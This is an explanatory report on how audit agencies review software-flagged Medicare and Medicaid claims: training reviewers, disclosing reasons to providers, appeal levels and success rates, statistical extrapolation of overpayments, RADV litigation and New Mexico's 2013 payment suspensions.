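Nebraska Blue's policy *Inter-Rater Reliability* (2024) shows how an employer can set a trigger for retraining. At least once a year, the American health insurer tests how consistently its staff apply the criteria for medical necessity, though not how accurately. Staff with a year or more in the job should score at least 90 per cent, and newer staff at least 85 per cent. Anyone who scores lower gets an improvement plan and another test.

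An agency should not retrain its model on overrides that nobody has checked. If it used Team B's decisions, it would train the model on 130 improper claims marked as proper and 330 proper claims marked as improper, and the resulting errors could persist after the team had gone. The training data should include only cases confirmed by a second reading or other strong evidence, along with some random unflagged claims so that the model is not trained only on claims it flagged.

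### Delay, cost and uneven discretion

Careful review can be quick when the question is simple. DWP found that requests its model flagged and staff then approved took a median of one day longer to pay than requests that raised no fraud concerns. A dispute over whether a patient is homebound would take much longer. If the programme has not yet paid the claim, a small agency may need part of the money before the dispute is settled.

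Testing adds to the workload. At 10 hours a file, reviewing 1,000 flags takes 10,000 hours, and rereading 200 of them takes another 2,000. If the results helped Team B match Team A, the office would avoid 160 errors per 1,000 flags, or one for every 12.5 hours of rereading. It could then reread fewer files until the tool, the policy or the staff changed.

Reviewers may also resent the extra steps. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which people often found the measures that most reduced overreliance frustrating or cumbersome. If an office required every step for every $30 claim, reviewers would probably make careless provisional judgements and give copied reasons.

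Discretion also makes outcomes depend on who reviews the file. Team A has a 37.5 per cent chance of clearing a wrongly flagged provider, and Team B has a 17.5 per cent chance. Removing the power to override would treat these providers equally, but only by upholding all 400 wrong flags. It would be better to assign files at random, so that no provider can choose a lenient reviewer, and to use the blind readings to find out why the teams differ.

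An agency that has the resources for only one of these measures should start with blind second readings of a small random sample. Provisional judgements and written reasons may improve its decisions, but it could not tell whether they had without the second readings.

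## How can an audited provider challenge a finding?

Even careful reviewers make some wrong findings. The provider often notices first, because it knows the patient and keeps the records, but it can respond properly only if it knows why the reviewer decided against it.

A federal appeals court made this point in November 2026 in a case about Florida Medicaid patients. The state had told people that their income was too high without giving the figures behind the decision, so they could not tell whether officials had used the wrong income, counted the wrong people in the household or applied the wrong limit. According to The Florida Trib's *Appeals court upholds ruling that Florida’s Medicaid termination notices were unconstitutional* (2026), the court wrote that a person in that position "does not know what objection to make". Florida must now state the household size and income it used.

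Courts may require fewer procedural protections for a company that owes money than for a patient who is losing insurance. But a home-care agency has the same difficulty challenging a decision if the letter says only that its records do not support the payment.

### What the provider needs to know

| Information | Example from the invented Tarn Lane audit | How the agency could use it |
|---|---|---|
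| The claims | The number, dates and amount of each of the ten payments | Find the right records |
| The rule | The homebound rule in force on those dates | Check that the reviewer applied the right version |
| The reviewer's reasons | The therapist's note about the walk to the corner shop | Send a doctor's letter about the patient's condition |
| The tool's part | Software chose the agency for its growth but did not read the files | Decide whether the tool is worth contesting |
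| The sample | The list of 1,200 claims and the method of choosing 50 | Repeat the calculation |

How much the provider needs to know about the tool depends on what the tool did. Tarn Lane would gain little by proving that its growth was legitimate, because the nurse based her findings on the files. If a language model had reported that a doctor's order was missing, Tarn Lane would need to know which pages the model had searched. If a model had picked the 50 claims because they looked risky, Tarn Lane could object that those claims did not represent the other 1,150.

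*Emerging Legal Defenses Against AI-Assisted Medicare Audits*, a lawyer's opinion article in RACmonitor, argues that it may be impossible to obtain a record of what the software considered. Without that record, neither the provider nor a judge can check the software's part in the finding. The article also makes a weaker argument, that human certification of AI audits is a fiction because nobody can review everything the software analysed. However, a nurse judging one payment needs to check only that patient's file.

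### Would disclosure help dishonest providers?

Agencies have some reason to keep their methods secret. ICD10monitor's *Defenses Against Medicare Audits Based on Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, by the same lawyer, describes an "arms race" between billing and auditing software. In his example, an electronic record system let doctors copy standard text into patients' charts, which increased what Medicare paid. Recovery auditors then searched for copied text, and Medicare recovered more than $1 billion. He adds that copied text can be accurate if two patients have similar problems.

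Suppose a tool flags any two visit notes that are at least 90 per cent identical. An honest agency can defend itself without knowing this threshold, as long as the auditor tells it which two notes matched, because it could then show that both visits took place. Disclosing the threshold could let a dishonest agency reword its invented notes until they were only 85 per cent identical.

An agency should always disclose the reasons for a finding, but it can usually withhold the thresholds it uses to select cases. If an auditor relies on a score as evidence, a judge or an independent expert bound to confidentiality should be able to examine how the tool produced it. Conditions of payment should be public because this helps providers comply. For example, a provider that learns that orders need a signature can start getting them signed.

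Some information will leak anyway. A consultant who collected 200 audit letters might work out roughly where a threshold lies. Random audits limit the damage, since a provider cannot avoid them by staying below a threshold.

### The five levels of a Medicare appeal

CMS's *Original Medicare (Fee-for-service) Appeals* lists five levels:

| Level | Who decides | Relation to CMS |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Redetermination | A Medicare Administrative Contractor (MAC) | A contractor that also pays claims and collects overpayments |
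| 2. Reconsideration | A Qualified Independent Contractor | A separate contractor |
| 3. Hearing, or review of the file | The Office of Medicare Hearings and Appeals (OMHA) | In the same government department, but outside CMS |
| 4. Review | The Medicare Appeals Council | In the same department, but outside CMS |
| 5. Judicial review | A federal district court | Outside the department |

At the third level, the provider can put its case to an administrative law judge in person, by telephone or by video. It must file within 60 days of receiving the second-level decision, and in 2026 at least $200 must be in dispute, according to Noridian's *Administrative Law Judge (ALJ)*. A provider can combine several claims to reach that amount.

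The law generally gives the judge 90 days to decide, though the provider can waive the limit, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General. The average wait exceeded 90 days in every fiscal year from 2009 to 2023, and peaked at 1,430 days, or almost four years, in 2020, according to HHS. It fell to 71 days in 2024, was 74 in 2025, and stood at 69 for 2026 when the department updated its figures in August.

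HHS attributes the delays to requests rising between 2012 and 2017 faster than its staff could decide them. More than 886,000 appeals were pending in 2015, according to the American Hospital Association, which sued over the backlog with several hospitals. A federal court ordered the department to meet annual targets for reducing the backlog. Settlements and a fall in new appeals helped. Appeals from recovery audits dropped from nearly 50,000 at the end of 2015 to 774 in 2018. If software lets contractors produce findings much faster than judges can hear appeals, the delays could return.

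A long wait does most harm at the third level of appeal, because Medicare can collect an overpayment while the provider waits for a judge. It must generally hold off collecting while a prompt appeal is at the first two levels. A provider that won after four years would get its money back, but it might have gone out of business by then.

### How often do providers win?

*Decision Statistics* (2025), published by the Office of Medicare Hearings and Appeals, gives the results at the third level of appeal. The last full year it covers is fiscal year 2024. The results differ depending on whether they are counted by appeal or by claim, because one appeal can include many claims.

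| Result in fiscal year 2024 | Share of appeals | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 27.5 per cent | 16.7 per cent |
| Partially favourable | 2.5 per cent | 21.6 per cent |
| Unfavourable | 47.6 per cent | 42.6 per cent |
| Dismissed | 22.4 per cent | 19.1 per cent |

Appellants won at least something in 30 per cent of appeals, or 39 per cent if dismissed appeals are excluded. Counted by claim, the figures are 38 and 47 per cent.

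Whether appeals became more successful depends on whether dismissed appeals are counted. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of all appeals that succeeded at least partly rose from 18 to 30 per cent, but among appeals that were not dismissed, it fell from 47 to 39 per cent. OMHA dismissed 61 per cent of appeals in 2018, probably in part because many hospitals and other providers settled, and these dismissals lowered that year's success rate for all appeals.

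These figures also include appeals by patients and disputes unrelated to audits, so they cannot measure how often judges overturn findings that began with a software flag.

### Why the overturn rate is not the error rate

Providers choose which findings to appeal, and they are more likely to contest one that seems plainly wrong or costs them a lot. The share of appealed findings that are overturned may therefore be much higher than the share of all findings that are wrong. It could also be lower, if many providers with good cases cannot afford to appeal.

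An overturn rate can reveal little because it covers only the decisions that were appealed. In 2024, for example, private Medicare Advantage insurers refused 4.1 million requests to approve treatment, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.5 per cent of the refusals, and 80.7 per cent of those appeals succeeded.

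Successful appeals thus reversed about 9 per cent of all refusals. Assuming every reversal was right, the insurers' error rate was 9 per cent if all the uncontested refusals were right, and 98 per cent if they were all wrong. The true rate is presumably in between, but it cannot be calculated from the appeals.

A finding can be reversed even when the reviewer made no mistake. Tarn Lane won two of its claims by producing orders that had been missing from the files. The nurse had judged those files correctly on the evidence she had.

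### How one mistake grows to $40,000

The details of a small sample matter a great deal when an auditor extrapolates from it. Suppose an auditor reviews 100 randomly chosen claims from a provider's 10,000 and finds a mean overpayment of $40 per claim. The point estimate, or best single guess, of the total overpayment is $40 × 10,000 = $400,000.

A different sample of 100 would give a somewhat different answer. To allow for this, CMS's manual generally tells contractors to demand the lower limit of a one-sided 90 per cent confidence interval. The calculation uses the standard deviation, which measures how much the overpayments vary between claims:

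Lower limit = number of claims × (mean overpayment − 1.28 × standard deviation ÷ √sample size)

If the standard deviation is $100, the lower limit is 10,000 × ($40 − 1.28 × $100 ÷ 10), or about $272,000. If auditors repeated the procedure many times, the limit would exceed the true overpayment in about one case in ten.

The auditor would demand more money after a larger sample, because the estimate would be more precise. With 400 claims and the same mean and standard deviation, the lower limit would be about $336,000.

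The margin protects the provider against an unlucky sample, but not against a reviewer's mistakes. Wrongly denying one $400 claim in the sample of 100 adds $4 to the mean and $40,000 to the point estimate. Correcting the mistake would also reduce the standard deviation slightly, so the lower limit would fall by less than the point estimate, about $31,000. The provider therefore has good reason to contest the denial, even if it would never hire a lawyer over $400.

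RACmonitor's article predicts that AI will end extrapolation by making it cheap to review every claim. Reviewing every claim would remove sampling error but not the AI's mistakes, and reviewers would have far more findings to check.

### When may an auditor extrapolate?

The Social Security Act lets a Medicare contractor extrapolate only if the government has determined that the provider has a "sustained or high level of payment error", or if documented attempts to educate the provider have failed to correct its errors. CMS's manual treats an error rate of at least 50 per cent in an earlier review as one sign of a high level of error. Tarn Lane's rate of 20 per cent would not meet that benchmark, so the contractor would need another ground for extrapolating.

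The Act does not allow a provider to appeal the government's determination that the level of error is high or sustained. The provider can still dispute the findings on individual claims, the choice of sample and the arithmetic. To dispute the sample, it needs the full list of claims from which the auditor drew it, so that it can check whether every claim had a known chance of selection.

General complaints about fairness are less likely to succeed. In November 2026, the appeals court that had ruled against Florida upheld the dismissal of a medical device supplier's challenge to a $2.5 million Medicare repayment demand. The supplier had not shown that the auditors' methodology violated the statute or the supplier's right to due process, according to Ferrarin (2026), in *11th Circ. Backs $2.5M Medicare Audit Repayment Demand*.

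### The dispute over Medicare Advantage

Private insurers have had more success challenging extrapolation in RADV audits, which check the diagnoses behind their Medicare Advantage payments. Suppose CMS samples 200 of an insurer's 50,000 members and finds an average overpayment of $500 per member. The insurer would repay $100,000 for the sample alone, but extrapolating to all its members would give a point estimate of $25 million.

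A 2023 rule allowed CMS to extrapolate in these audits and removed the "fee-for-service adjuster". The adjuster was meant to account for unsupported diagnoses in traditional Medicare data, which CMS uses to set the insurers' payments. Insurers argue that without it, CMS holds their records to a stricter standard than the traditional Medicare data.

On 25 September 2025, a federal judge in Texas sided with the insurer Humana and vacated the rule, so it no longer had legal effect. The judge concluded that CMS had violated procedural requirements for rulemaking, according to Becker's *Judge sides with Humana, tosses Medicare Advantage audit rule*. The court sent the matter back to the agency, as Crowell & Moring's *Court Vacates CMS’s 2023 Final Rule on RADV Audits* explains. Because the ruling was procedural, it does not settle whether extrapolation is fair. It also does not affect provider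 audits in traditional Medicare.

The government appealed that November, according to Georgetown Law's *Humana Inc. et al. v. Kennedy et al*. Brewer (2026) reported in *5th Circ. Hints CMS Medicare Advantage Rule May Violate APA* that the judges at the 5 October 2026 hearing seemed hesitant to accept that CMS had followed the proper steps. The dispute was still unresolved in late November.

CMS has proposed a rule, known as CRUSH, that would again allow extrapolation without the adjuster, starting with the audits for 2018. The public can comment until 19 January 2027. The proposal would also let CMS use smaller samples by drawing them from subgroups of members, according to Legal 500's *RADV Returns To Center Stage In CMS’s CRUSH Proposed Rule* (2026). Smaller samples would save coders' time, but each mistake would change the estimate more. In the example of 10,000 claims, one wrongly denied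 $400 claim in a sample of 50 would add $80,000 to the point estimate.

CMS has continued its audits during the dispute. It expects to issue the first findings, for 2018 and 2019, by the end of 2026.

### New Mexico's suspended providers

A Medicare provider can appeal a finding through five levels, but can only submit a rebuttal to a payment suspension. A Medicaid case from New Mexico shows how much damage a suspension can do before anyone has properly tested the allegations.

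In June 2013, New Mexico's Human Services Department stopped Medicaid payments to 15 non-profit organisations that treated mental illness and addiction. It acted on an audit of case files and business practices by the Boston firm Public Consulting Group. The department announced that the audit had found nearly $36 million in potential overbilling, according to Santa Fe Reporter's *Anticlimactic Revelation* (2015).

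In July 2013, the New Mexico Human Services Department defended its decision to suspend payments in testimony to state legislators. *Sec. Squier Testifies Before LFC on BH Audit* (2013) reports an error rate above 57 per cent in cases that could have affected patients' health and safety. The department did not accuse all 15 organisations of fraud, but said that federal law required it to suspend payments when allegations were credible. The federal rules also allow exceptions for good cause.

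The auditors had been more cautious. Their review of case files "did not uncover what it would consider to be credible allegations of fraud", according to a redacted version that Nonprofit Quarterly (2013) quoted. KUNM, a local radio station, reported that the audit's summary left the state to decide whether any allegations of fraud were credible.

The providers had little chance to respond because they had not received the audit. They still did not have it in January 2014, according to Nonprofit Quarterly's *Due Process Rights for Nonprofits* (2014). Attorney General Gary King refused to release most of it, saying this would compromise criminal investigations. His successor, Hector Balderas, published most of the audit in January 2015, about 19 months after the suspensions, according to KUNM's *Balderas Releases 2013 Health Audit, With Redactions* (2015).

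By April 2016, state investigators had cleared all 15 organisations of fraud. They found about $1.16 million in overbilling, or 3 per cent of the original figure, according to *Balderas Clears Final Two Behavioral Health Providers* (2016), from the New Mexico Attorney General's Office. Open Minds' *New Mexico Attorney General Investigation Report Into Fraud Allegations* (2014) reports that investigators confirmed $19,000 of the more than $600,000 in overbilling alleged against one organisation, The Counseling Center.

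Balderas told legislators that the investigations had found regulatory violations by the organisations but no deliberate pattern of fraud, according to AP's *New Mexico AG clears last 2 mental health providers of fraud*. A state could reasonably have asked for the overbilled money back without stopping all payments.

Several of the organisations had closed before they were cleared, after the state cut off their funding, according to NM Political Report's *AG investigation clears final behavioral health providers* (2016). The state brought in Arizona companies to take over most of the services. About 30,000 people had used these services, according to the Washington Examiner's *No fraud charges against provider by New Mexico*, but that figure does not show how many patients went without treatment during the change.

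The New Mexico Human Services Department's *HSD Audit Statement* mentions new technology for detecting fraud only in general terms, so it is unclear whether software played any part in the case. The case is therefore evidence about suspending payments without disclosing the reasons, but not evidence that an algorithm failed.

The CRUSH proposal would help states suspend Medicaid payments quickly and let them rely on CMS's own determinations of fraud, according to Legal 500's *CMS’s CRUSH Proposed Rule Builds On New Exclusion And Enrollment Authorities* (2026). A state that relied on a CMS determination without asking for the evidence behind it might be unable to tell a provider what the provider had done wrong.

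### How much can appeals repair?

Appeals are a poor substitute for careful review. In the invented programme of 100,000 providers, hurried reviewers made 3,960 wrong findings and careful reviewers made 495. Suppose providers appeal against 30 per cent of wrong findings and win 80 per cent of those appeals. Appeals would then correct 24 per cent of the wrong findings, leaving about 3,010 from the hurried reviewers and 376 from the careful ones. Appeals would have to correct 87.5 per cent of the hurried reviewers' wrong findings to reduce them to the 495 that careful reviewers made before any appeals.

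Nor can appeals show that reviewers were too lenient, since no provider contests a decision in its favour.

An independent judge can catch a mistake that everyone in the audit office shares, such as the belief that an electronic signature needs a handwritten date. A judge who has never attended the office's training may ask which rule requires the date.

### Learning from reversals

An audit agency should record the reason for each successful appeal, as it does for overrides. If the provider produced a missing document, the agency may need to ask for records more clearly. If the reviewer or the tool applied the wrong rule, the same mistake probably affects providers that did not appeal, and the agency should reopen their cases without waiting for them to ask.

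Some providers accept a wrong finding when paying $400 costs less than contesting it, so uncontested findings are no more reliable as training data than unchecked overrides.

An agency can estimate how many uncontested findings were wrong by having reviewers reread a sample of the files without seeing the original findings. Suppose it makes 1,000 findings, providers appeal against 100 and judges overturn 60. Experienced reviewers then reread a random 90 of the 900 uncontested files and disagree with nine of the findings, which suggests that about 90 of the 900 were wrong. If the judges were also right, about 150 findings were wrong in total, most of them never appealed. The overall error rate would then be about 15 per cent, even though judges overturned 60 per cent of the findings that were appealed.
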